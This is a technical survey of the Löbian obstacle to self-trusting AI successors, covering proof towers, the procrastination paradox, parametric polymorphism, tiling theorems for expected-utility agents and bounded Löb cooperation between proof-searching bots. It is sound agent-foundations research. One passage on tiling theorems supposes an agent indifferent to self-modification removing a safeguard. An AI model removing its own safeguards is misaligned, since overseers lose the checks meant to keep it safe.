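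When an agent's goal is to get something done, consistency isn't enough, because a consistent system can still prove that a task will get done when it won't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore use a tower with the same countdown but stronger axioms, where each level assumes that whatever the level below proves is true.

Starting with a stronger system only delays the end of the chain. An agent that used all the levels PA+1, PA+2 and so on together could give its first successor PA+1,000,000, but it would have to pick some number, and each later successor would get a lower one. The chain can continue below PA, because PA proves the consistency of each system we get by restricting its induction axioms to formulas of limited complexity, but these systems also get weaker with each successor.

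The loss affects which actions an agent can prove safe. Suppose an action is safe only if PA+5 is consistent. The first agent and its first four successors can prove that the action is safe, but the fifth successor, which uses PA+5, can't. The method therefore produces worse reasoners, when self-improvement should produce better ones.

### Postponing the loss, and the procrastination paradox

Herreshoff found a sequence of systems that get weaker forever without reaching a bottom. People in the field call it Marcello's waterfall. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which most mathematicians believe to be consistent but which can't prove their own consistency. Let each system Tₙ consist of PA and the following assumption:

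*If none of the first n proofs in ZFC is a proof of a contradiction, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.*

Strictly, this is a list of axioms, one for each sentence that Tₙ₊₁ might prove. Checking n proofs is a finite task, so if ZFC is consistent, every Tₙ proves the "if" part, and an agent that uses Tₙ can trust one that uses Tₙ₊₁. An agent that uses T₀ can therefore build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₂, and so on without end.

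This endless chain doesn't make the systems inconsistent, because none of them can prove that ZFC has no contradiction further along. If there were such a contradiction, the chain would stop there with plain PA, and the waterfall would be an ordinary countdown from a very large number.

The agents can now trust their successors, but they may never do anything. Suppose one of them has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Agent 0 can press it today or leave it to agent 1, agent 1 can press it tomorrow or leave it to agent 2, and so on. Agent n uses Tₙ and follows a reasonable-looking rule: if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, it doesn't press the button itself, and otherwise it does.

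Agent 0 reasons in T₀ about what agent 1 will do:

1. If agent 1 presses the button, a later agent than agent 0 has pressed it.
2. If agent 1 doesn't press it, then T₁ proves that an agent after agent 1 will.
3. Whatever T₁ proves is true, so in this case too, a later agent presses the button.

Agent 0 does not press the button because it has proved that a later agent will. Every later agent reasons the same way about its successors, so no agent ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

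Each Tₙ is consistent but proves the false statement that someone will press the button after day n. No agent can detect the mistake from inside its system. If the chain stopped somewhere, the last agent would have no successor to trust and would press the button. Tₙ can't prove that the chain never stops, so the false theorem never leads to a contradiction.

We could weaken the waterfall so that each system assumes only that the next one is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all of these assumptions are true, so the agents never prove anything false. Whether this gives them enough trust depends on the goal. As in the countdown from PA+10, it is enough for avoiding accidents, but not for leaving the button to someone else, so the agents would have to press it themselves.

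*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which derives limits on self-improvement from computability theory, describes this line of work as studying how agents can reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". The Löbian obstacle is a case of conservatism, since the agent refuses a good successor. Procrastination is a third kind of failure, in which the reasoning is consistent and the agents trust each other, but each agent's trust in its successor is based only on that successor's trust in the next one.

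### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein proposed a method called parametric polymorphism that lets every generation use the same system. The term comes from programming, where it refers to code that works unchanged for many types of data. Here a single proof has to work for every value of a number K.

We add a new symbol K to PA, which stands for some natural number without specifying which, and call the new system PA[K]. For every formula φ, it has the axiom

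if K > 0 and PA[K] proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).

PA[K] thus has a kind of trust in its own proofs, but it has to lower K by one each time it uses it.

We can show by induction that the system is sound. When K is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because they only apply when K is greater than 0. Suppose that all the theorems of PA[K] are true when K is 5. Then if PA[K] proves φ(K), φ(5) is true, which is what the axioms require when K is 6. The same argument works from any value of K to the next, so the theorems are true for every value of K.

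The agent's rule is to take an action only if PA[K] proves that no accident will happen in the K steps from the start of that action. Suppose building B takes one step, which is harmless in itself. The agent can prove that building B satisfies the rule:

1. If K is 0, there are no steps to worry about.
2. If K is greater than 0, B will take an action only if PA[K] proves that the action is safe for K steps.
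3. By the axiom, B's action is then safe for K − 1 steps.
4. Together with the step it takes to build B, this makes K safe steps.

So the agent builds B, which uses the same system and can build its own successor by the same argument. Since the theorem is true for every value of K, we can conclude that there will never be an accident. The agent itself proves only that there will be no accident for K steps, and it can't generalise from K to all numbers.

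The agents avoid the procrastination paradox. If an agent leaves the button to its successors, it has a proof in PA[K] that one of them will press it, and everything PA[K] proves is true. The argument that misled agent 0 fails here because it would require the agent to trust its successor's proof when K is 0.

This kind of trust works only when time passes. Suppose an agent remembers having proved that an action is safe for K steps but has deleted the proof. From the fact that a proof exists, it can conclude only that the action is safe for K − 1 steps. Its rule requires K, so it has to find the proof again. The same happens if another agent that uses PA[K] reports having found such a proof. An agent of this kind can therefore let a copy of itself make its future decisions, but it can't act on the copy's advice now. The method also requires a goal that can be divided into steps, such as avoiding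 accidents or meeting a deadline.

Despite the Löbian obstacle, an agent that uses PA[K] can prove, for any number of steps K, that its successor won't cause an accident, even when the successor is an exact copy. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the obstacle to forbid "full certification" of a successor. That is right if full certification means proving that everything the successor's system proves is true, but an agent may only need the weaker proof about accidents.

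### An implementation in a theorem prover

PA is a poor language for describing real software, so it wasn't obvious that anyone could carry out these arguments in practice. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar addressed this question in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL), which is much more expressive than the language of PA.

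"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" describes an implementation of the principle "if φ is provable, then φ", where "provable" refers to proofs in HOL. Löb's theorem applies to HOL too, so the implementation needs the extra assumption that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that ZFC can't prove there is one. This assumption makes it possible to construct a model of HOL inside HOL, a mathematical structure in which all of HOL's theorems are true. If φ is provable, it is true in the model. The paper then shows how to ensure that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so φ itself is true. The reflection is called "proof-producing" because the system derives each instance of the principle as a theorem that HOL4 checks.

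One large cardinal gives an agent one level of trust, as when an agent using PA+1 trusts a successor that uses PA. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the construction by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which they used to implement what they call model polymorphism. This adapts parametric polymorphism to HOL, with levels of the hierarchy replacing the parameter K.

Fallenstein and Kumar showed that a machine can check this kind of reasoning about self-trust in HOL, a logic that people use to verify real programs. The extra assumptions are much stronger than anything ordinary verification needs, though most set theorists consider them plausible. They designed model polymorphism for verifying systems that can replace themselves, but they did not build such a system. Doing so would still require the hard work of describing the system in HOL and proving its actions safe.

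### Changing what counts as trust

The proposals discussed so far adjust the formal system but still require an agent to prove that its successor's conclusions are true. Other proposals change what the agent has to establish.

The mathematician Nik Weaver added a new predicate to Peano arithmetic that means "assertible", and let agents act when they can prove that a suitable statement is assertible. His systems can prove that all their own theorems are assertible, so an agent can endorse a successor's reasoning by the same standard it applies to its own. Löb's theorem doesn't block this because the systems lack the step from "φ is assertible" to φ. But without that step, an agent can show only that its successor's actions will meet the standard of assertibility, not that they will achieve the goal. It can't even prove that contradictions are not assertible.

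In the chocolate model, we can use Löb's theorem to help the agent. Let X say yes to chocolate, and let it accept Y exactly when PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. Let X′ be a program with different code that follows the same rule, with X′ in place of X. We want PA to prove the sentence

R: "X accepts every program that X′ accepts."

Suppose that R has a proof and that X′ accepts some program Z. Then PA proves that Z says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X′ would accept. Combined with the proof of R, this yields a proof that Z accepts only programs that X would accept, so X accepts Z. We have shown in PA that if R is provable, then R is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves R, and X accepts X′.

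If PA is sound, X is also a winner. Every program X accepts says yes to chocolate and accepts only what X would accept, so the same is true of every later generation. But X never proves this. Its rule compares a successor's standards with its own and doesn't mention winning, so someone who trusts PA has to supply the argument that the rule leads to good results. The rule also makes X reject some improvements, such as a successor that follows the same rule with PA+1, because that successor can recognise more good programs than X can.

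#### Logics of belief

The obstacle isn't specific to arithmetic. Philosophers and game theorists model knowledge and belief with modal logics, where the box means "the agent knows that" or "the agent believes that". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions that together yield Löb's theorem for such a box:

- the language contains self-referential sentences of the kind used in Löb's proof;
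- the agent knows the consequences of what it knows (the counterpart of P2);
- if it knows something, it knows that it knows it (the counterpart of P3);
- it knows every theorem of the logic (the counterpart of P1).

The most common logic of knowledge, S5, meets the last three conditions and has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. If its language also meets the first condition, S5 is inconsistent for the same reason that GL would be with □p → p as an axiom. The most common logic of belief, KD45, assumes only that the agent's beliefs don't contradict each other, not that they are true. If its language meets the first condition, KD45 is still inconsistent, by the argument of Gödel's second theorem.

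Defenders of these logics can answer that their languages have no such self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people can understand such sentences and advanced AI systems will too. He adds that game theorists already use self-reference when they define common knowledge, roughly as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". This second point is weaker than it looks, because adding common knowledge to S5 doesn't make it inconsistent. Common knowledge doesn't involve a conditional like the one in Löb's proof, "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

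Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem. He wants to keep the principle that knowledge is true, and the second and fourth conditions belong to every standard modal logic, so the natural one to drop is the third, that agents always know what they know. Many philosophers already doubt that this holds for people. But a proof-based agent can't drop it, because P3 is a fact about what PA proves, and describing PA in a different modal logic doesn't change that. A Löb-safe logic may describe human knowledge better without showing how to build an agent that can approve its successor.

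#### Trust as a belief outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, argues that the problem comes from treating an agent as only a formal system. Formulas have no meaning until something connects them to the world, and the rules of a logic can't guarantee that the connection is right. A chess program whose rules omit castling will draw false conclusions about some positions even if its reasoning is valid. So every agent that acts on its reasoning must already believe, without proof, that its logic is sound for its situation. The post argues that the agent can then apply this belief to proofs from any source, including its successor.

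Adding the belief "L is sound" to a logic L gives a stronger system, L′, which can prove that L is sound but not that L′ itself is. An agent using L′ can then trust a successor that uses only L, but not one that shares its belief in L's soundness. When a commenter asked what the agent is supposed to do differently, the reply was that the successor doesn't need that belief, because the first agent relies only on the proofs the successor produces in L.

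This reply works for one generation. A successor that only has to prove things in L doesn't need the belief, just as an agent with PA+1 can trust one with PA. But a successor that has to build another agent needs a reason to trust that agent, so the theories must again get weaker with each generation. The post is right that people rely on their reasoning without a proof that it is sound, but it doesn't explain how to program this attitude into an agent so that the agent can recognise and approve of it in its successor.

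### Tiling results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on tiling has moved away from proof-based agents. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that maximise expected utility, partly because Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's failure there removes an obstacle but doesn't show that such agents will trust themselves, which Demski and colleagues set out to prove for two versions of updateless decision theory.

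In one model, an agent's policy is a table that lists an action for every observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which overwrite other entries in the table. For any policy that includes self-modifications, there is another that has the same outward behaviour but starts with the final entries. The model's world is fair, meaning that the payoff depends only on outward behaviour. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can get the same payoff by choosing the final entries directly.

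They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one computation. It has no later self to trust, so the Vingean principle does not apply.

A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, without knowing what it will do in other situations. Such an agent can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it can't remember what it pressed on the first. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red now. It would therefore gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

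The main theorem therefore assumes that problems of this kind don't arise. It also assumes that a self-modification changes only one entry and can't trigger further modifications. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. By fairness, modifying a later choice is worth no more than acting normally now and happening to make that later choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of an action now and an action later.
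3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this best combination if it acts normally now and its later self picks the action with the highest expected utility.
4. It knows that its later self will choose in exactly this way.
5. So it expects to do at least as well without modifying itself.

The agent needs to predict only the rule that will produce its later action, not the action itself, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle. But Demski and colleagues admit that step 3 relies on a very strong assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent must know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

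The theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modification. The agent may still be indifferent to some modifications, so it could remove a safeguard when it expects to do equally well either way.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the assumption behind step 3. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choices, provided the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. That would suit a learning agent better, but the error can still be large on the one occasion when the agent considers an irreversible change. Demski and colleagues point to a related difficulty: an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

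Demski has continued to work on the problem. In notes posted in October 2025, abramdemski (2025) describes an attempt to improve the theorems by letting different instances of the agent communicate, an idea that excited Scott Garrabrant after a talk on the earlier results. The first proof sketch was wrong, and several drafts followed. *Coherent Care* mentions a second paper and plans for another tiling theorem.

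Abram Demski has since shifted his emphasis from self-modification to trust between different reasoners. According to his mentor page at MATS, a research training programme, he has given lower priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens in AI companies. He represents human scientific progress by one logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes, and AI progress by another. He asks when the first should trust the second. People would be in agent A's position, unable to reproduce their successor's reasoning and with no guarantee that it uses their system.

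## Adding limits: do the results hold when proofs must be short?

Most of the results so far put no limit on the length of the proofs an agent can find. The first check on such a result is to replace "φ has a proof" with "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", written □ₖφ, and see whether the argument still works. We count symbols rather than lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store.

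Bounded FairBot has a proof budget k. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search always ends. Bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot at every budget, because a sound system cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. It cooperates with CooperateBot once k is large enough to fit the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

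The match against its own copy is harder to predict. For large k, the two copies cooperate. This is surprising because each copy seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches would run out and both agents would defect. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. He reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that all of them either gave the wrong answer or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

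### Löb's theorem with a budget

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the provability conditions P1 to P3. When proof length is limited, the symbols needed to apply each condition count toward the limit. Let S be the formal system and let e(n) be the number of symbols S needs to verify a proof of n symbols.

| Condition | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | If S proves φ, then S proves □φ. | If S proves φ in n symbols, then S proves □ₙφ in at most e(n) symbols. |
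| P2 | Proofs of φ → χ and φ yield a proof of χ. | If the two proofs have a and b symbols, the new one has a + b plus a constant. |
| P3 | S proves □φ → □□φ. | S proves that if □ₙφ holds, then □ₙφ has a proof of at most e(n) symbols. |

Critch assumes that S can describe every computable function, allows abbreviations, and uses binary or an equally compact notation for numbers, so that k takes only about log k symbols. Given a proof of "φ(k) for every k", we can therefore prove φ for a particular k by adding a few lines with about log k symbols.

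His theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose S proves, for every k,

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) can be any computable function that grows faster than the work needed to verify a proof of about log k symbols.

To see how this works, take f(k) = k, suppose that e is a polynomial, and call a proof "short" if it has at most (log k)² symbols. By a version of the diagonal lemma that allows for the variable k, there is a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". S can now reason as follows:

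1. Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof. Verifying that proof takes at most e((log k)²) symbols, so there is also a proof of about that length that ψ(k) has a short proof.
2. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of p(k). Its length is at most a polynomial in log k, which is less than k once k is large.
3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is true.
4. So for every large k, if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k). This is what ψ(k) states, so ψ(k) holds for every large k.
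5. The argument up to this point has a fixed length, because it treats k as a variable. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the result is a short proof of ψ(k).
6. By step 4, p(k) is true.

A proof can therefore be about k without being anywhere near k symbols long, which is why the agents' budgets don't run out.

Let p(k) be the statement that bounded FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, and S can prove this from their code. So p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. If k is too small for the search to find a proof of p(k), both copies defect.

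Critch extends this to agents with different code and different budgets. A proof about an opponent has to refer to the opponent's code, so he lets the search limit grow with the length of that code. Suppose two agents each cooperate whenever they find a proof, within such a limit, that the other cooperates. They will cooperate with each other if both budgets exceed some threshold. If e(n) is proportional to n, as Critch expects for practical theorem provers, adding 7ℓ² symbols to the budget is enough for an opponent whose code is ℓ symbols long.

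The proof applies the bounded theorem only once, to the statement "for all budgets m and n greater than k, the two agents cooperate". Specialising a proof of this statement to any pair of budgets above k adds little to its length, and both agents find the resulting proof.

### A gap in the published proof

In July 2026 Levine asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to check a large set of open problems that another model had written. While checking them, it found a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on 28 July.

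Levine lists "internal domination" among the things still to be established for a specific system. This suggests the gap concerns the condition on f. The 2016 proof treats the true fact that f(k) eventually exceeds certain other lengths as something S can prove, but a system can't prove every true fact about how fast a function grows.

A simple example shows that this matters. Let p(k) be "none of the first k candidate proofs in S proves 0=1". Let f be computed by a program that checks the first k candidates and returns 0 if any proves 0=1, and k otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) is always k, so f grows fast enough.

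S can also prove the theorem's assumption for this f. If one of the first k candidates proves 0=1, then f(k) is 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. If none of them does, p(k) is true. The theorem as first stated would then imply that S proves p(k) for every large k, and so proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The theorem therefore needs the stronger hypothesis that S itself can prove that f grows fast enough.

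Ordinary bounded FairBot avoids this problem because its limit is k, and PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any given polynomial in log k. The remaining task is to show that S can verify its own proofs using proofs of polynomial length, and to prove this inside S.

Even with the gap repaired, the theorem guarantees only that a threshold for k exists, and nobody knows how large it is. Levine poses finding it as an open problem and asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need, given a k-symbol proof of □P → P. A designer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide what budget to give an agent. As a first step, Levine suggests running limited searches in a weak formal system for two specific agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

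A limit on proof length also doesn't make the search practical, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with k.

### A fully specified proof system

Critch's theorem applies to any system that meets his assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues instead fix one system, S, and prove what they need about it. S consists of PA, two extra symbols for the actions C and D, and an axiom about those symbols. They measure a proof's length by the number of symbols in it, write budgets in binary, and don't use abbreviations.

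The hardest part was bounding e(n), the length of proof S needs to verify one of its own proofs of length n. Critch and his later co-authors Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had assumed that e(n) is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough, and that S can prove this too. Such a polynomial grows quickly, but Löb's argument requires verifying only proofs whose length is a polynomial in log k. Raising that length to the 16th power still gives a polynomial in log k, which stays below k once k is large enough. However, the weaker bound may well raise the threshold for k, which would matter to a designer.

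The researchers checked all this in Lean. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and about 96,000 of those lines are for the bound on self-verification. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean's kernel checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but it can't check whether a definition captures what the researchers meant, so readers still need to examine ten basic definitions, including those of proof length and of what a program does when it runs.

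In an earlier version of the project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, the researchers first proved by hand the outcomes of all 45 pairings of nine programs, including each program against itself. They then had an automated system of AI agents try to prove the same outcomes, and it succeeded for 40. Levine notes that this version used a proof calculus made for the purpose, whereas the later one uses PA.

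The later version covers twelve programs and determines the outcomes of 69 of their 78 pairings. Some of these outcomes hold at every budget, such as bounded FairBot's defection against DefectBot. Others, such as bounded FairBot's cooperation with its copy, hold only for sufficiently large k. The outcomes of the remaining nine pairings depend on an open question about the length of certain proofs.

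### FairBot against its mirror image

CupodBot, the mirror image of bounded FairBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. As we showed earlier, when the two play without limits, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) listed the match with limits as an open problem. Löb's theorem doesn't help here, because neither agent searches for a statement that would make itself true.

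Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem by symmetry. Suppose we exchange C and D everywhere in both programs:

1. Bounded FairBot becomes CupodBot, and CupodBot becomes bounded FairBot. So we have the same match, with the players in each other's places.
2. Each search is now for the mirror image of the original statement. If every proof has a mirror image of the same length, each new search succeeds exactly when the original one did.
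3. Each exchanged program therefore takes the opposite action to the original. Since exchanging the actions turns FairBot into CupodBot, CupodBot does the opposite of what FairBot does.
4. One of them cooperates and the other defects. FairBot never cooperates with a defector if S is sound, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This works for every k, provided both programs have the same budget.

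Step 2 could fail if the system used 0 for C and 1 for D, because 0 and 1 have different properties in arithmetic and exchanging them could make a valid proof invalid. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for the two actions, with an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. Exchanging the symbols then turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.

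Sentences about programs raise a similar problem because they usually refer to a program by its code number, which doesn't change when we exchange the symbols. The researchers instead refer to each program with an expression that contains the action symbols. This expression denotes either the program or its mirror image, depending on which symbol stands for 0.

The argument relies on a system designed to treat the two actions alike. It doesn't cover every system that Critch, Dennis and Russell had in mind, since a proof and its mirror image may differ in length in some of them. Still, the outcome probably isn't just a result of the design, because the unbounded equations have the same solution.

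### An agent that defects against everyone

Critch, Dennis and Russell also discuss DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection"), which searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects if it finds one within its budget and cooperates otherwise. In one of their examples, it cooperates with CooperateBot, which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent if k is large enough. Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q that its opponent does. "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" is equivalent to "p or q", so

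p ↔ □ₖ(p or q).

Adding a few symbols to a proof of p gives a proof of "p or q". So S can prove that if p has a proof of at most, say, k/2 symbols, then DIMCID finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p is true for all large enough k. The argument never uses q, so this holds whatever the opponent does.

The proof DIMCID finds is spurious in the same way as the proof that leads an agent to take $5 instead of $10. "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true against CooperateBot only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. Experts missed this, which is a good reason to have a machine check such examples.

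The result also settles another of their open problems, how bounded FairBot and DIMCID play against each other. DIMCID defects, so FairBot finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and it defects too.

### Why a failed search is hard to certify

An agent that acts because its proof search failed is harder to reason about than one that acts because its search succeeded, since it is harder to show that no proof exists than to show that one does.

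One might hope that whenever a search of up to k symbols fails, there is a proof of at most k symbols of what the program does as a result. The following program shows that this can't be true in general:

```
AntiBot(X):
    if S has a proof of at most k symbols that
       "AntiBot(AntiBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

When AntiBot plays against itself, it searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects. If it found one, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects, which means every proof that it defects has more than k symbols. S can still prove that AntiBot defects with a much longer proof that traces the failed search.

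Duclaux and colleagues give an example of how limiting proof length affects a game. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against bounded FairBot, the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. FairBot also cooperates if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate.

We can see at once that CupodTrollBot cooperates, because FairBot is not CupodBot. S can easily prove that they are different programs. But to conclude that CupodTrollBot's search fails, S also needs to know that it won't prove the opposite. It needs a limited form of its own consistency:

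Con(n): no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction.

Despite Gödel's second theorem, S can prove Con(n) for any particular n, since this takes only a finite check. The shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some constant ε > 0, by a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it isn't known whether a proof of about n symbols exists. They call this question the bounded consistency problem.

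In all nine undecided pairings, some agent's search depends on the bounded consistency problem. For instance, if FairBot finds its proof about CupodTrollBot, we can turn that proof into a proof of Con(n) that is about k symbols long, for an n only slightly smaller than k. So nobody can show that FairBot finds the proof without also solving the bounded consistency problem. Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention that such proofs don't fit in the budget, then repeat their main calculations on the opposite assumption.

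Whether the required proofs fit within the length limit is an open question, but the answer makes little difference to how common cooperation is in the simulations. These model populations of eight programs that read each other's code, where programs with above-average payoffs become more common. The answer affects two of the pairings. If the proofs don't fit, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations end in full cooperation. If they do fit, 959 end in full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting when the simulation stops.

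Proof limits can also distinguish agents that act identically without them. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Without limits, its equation is p ↔ □(p → q), which has the same solution as FairBot's p ↔ □q, so the two always act alike. With limits, we know what bounded FairBot does against CupodBot, but the outcome of CIMCIC against CupodBot is still open. The symmetry argument doesn't apply because CupodBot isn't CIMCIC's mirror image.

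Critch, Dennis and Russell had narrowed this match to three possible outcomes, and Duclaux and colleagues show which proofs each one depends on:

- If CIMCIC finds its proof, both agents cooperate.
- If CIMCIC finds no proof but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If neither search succeeds, CIMCIC defects and CupodBot cooperates, as they would without limits.

### PrudentBot with a limited search

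PrudentBot is the most important agent whose results don't carry over directly. The unbounded version looks for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and for a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell asked for a bounded version, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that runs both tests in S with the same budget k.

This version defects against CooperateBot at every budget, because a sound system can't prove that CooperateBot defects against anyone. It is also unexploitable. But when it plays against a copy of itself, the second test requires a proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does so because its own search of up to k symbols fails, and the proof of that failure must also fit within k symbols, which is the bounded consistency problem again. The two copies cooperate if the proof fits and defect otherwise. The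 same is true of PrudentBot against bounded FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues claimed in 2014 that all their theorems still hold when proof searches are limited, given the right parameters. Nobody has been able to show that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy when its two tests use the same limit on proof length, but the tests can use different limits.

Suppose the first test still has budget k, but the second has a budget K large enough for a proof that goes through the whole of a failed first search. An exponential function of k is enough. We can then show that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy:

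1. Consider the copy's match against DefectBot. Its first search either fails or succeeds.
2. If it fails, the copy defects. A proof can establish this by tracing the failed search, and it fits within K.
3. If it succeeds, S has a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. S also has a short proof that DefectBot defects, so S is inconsistent and proves everything. In particular, it proves that the copy defects against DefectBot, in only slightly more than k symbols.
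4. So the second test succeeds either way, and S can prove this for all k at once.
5. Only the first test remains, so PrudentBot cooperates with its copy exactly when there is a proof of at most k symbols that it does. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it cooperates for every large k.

If S is consistent, the case in step 3 never occurs, but S can't prove this for all k, so the argument has to cover it. The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot cooperates with a bounded FairBot that has budget k. A larger budget plays the same role for the bounded agent as PA+1 does for the unbounded one, and the 2014 claim holds for PrudentBot's main matches. Duclaux and colleagues report only outcomes that use one common budget, so their Lean proofs don't cover this argument.

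One drawback of this solution is that checking every candidate proof of up to K symbols would take a number of steps doubly exponential in k. A smaller K may be enough, depending on how short the proofs of bounded consistency can be.

The second drawback is that K must also be large enough for the opponent's budget. Suppose PrudentBot meets a bounded FairBot with a much larger budget n. A proof that this FairBot defects against DefectBot would yield a proof of Con for a number close to n, and any such proof needs at least about n^ε symbols. If that is more than K, PrudentBot can't find the proof, so it defects. But two of Critch's fair agents cooperate no matter how different their budgets are, as long as both exceed the threshold. PrudentBot could do the same only if K also grew with the budget it finds in its opponent's code.

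## Replacing proof with simulation or probability

An agent with a proof budget still acts only on proofs. Another way to check a result is to replace proof with a different kind of reasoning. The agent can run another program to see what it does, or assign probabilities to statements it hasn't proved. If the result still holds, it probably comes from self-reference and is more likely to apply to systems that never prove anything. Otherwise, it was specific to formal proof.

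### Cooperation by simulation

The obvious way to reward cooperation is to run the opponent's program and copy the result. But if both players submit a program that does this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the regress by adding a small probability ε of cooperating without looking:

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
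    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies play each other, the chain of simulations ends once a simulation takes the ε branch, which eventually happens with probability 1. That simulation returns C, and every program above it copies the C, so both players always cooperate.

The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1 this is 9, or 10 levels if we count the program that is actually playing. Just over half of runs use six simulations or fewer, but about one in a hundred uses 44 or more.

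DefectBot can slightly exploit GroundedFairBot because of the ε branch. With our usual payoffs, GroundedFairBot gets nothing in the 10 per cent of matches where it cooperates and 1 point in the others. It averages 0.9, 0.1 less than it would get by always defecting. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.01 but raises the average number of simulations to 99.

Two GroundedFairBots still form a program equilibrium. Suppose a player switches to a program that defects with probability q. Defecting gains the player 1 point each time, or q on average. GroundedFairBot copies the defection unless it takes the ε branch, so it defects with probability 0.9q, and the player loses 2 points each time it does. On average, the player gains q and loses 1.8q. The player can't avoid this loss with a program that defects only in the real match, because the program gets the same input there as in simulations.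 With our payoffs, the equilibrium holds for any ε up to 1/2.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The ε branch is like the first round, and also like level 0 in our tables, where FairBot cooperates by default. Simulation has no such default, so the programmer has to supply one.

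Results that depend on how proofs behave at level 0 can therefore change. Exchanging C and D in GroundedFairBot gives its mirror image, which defects with probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent. When the proof-based FairBot plays its own mirror image, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. In the simulation version, the outcome depends on which program's ε branch ends the chain of simulations. With ε = 0.1, GroundedFairBot cooperates about 53 per cent of the time and its mirror image about 47 per cent.

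### Simulators and provers together

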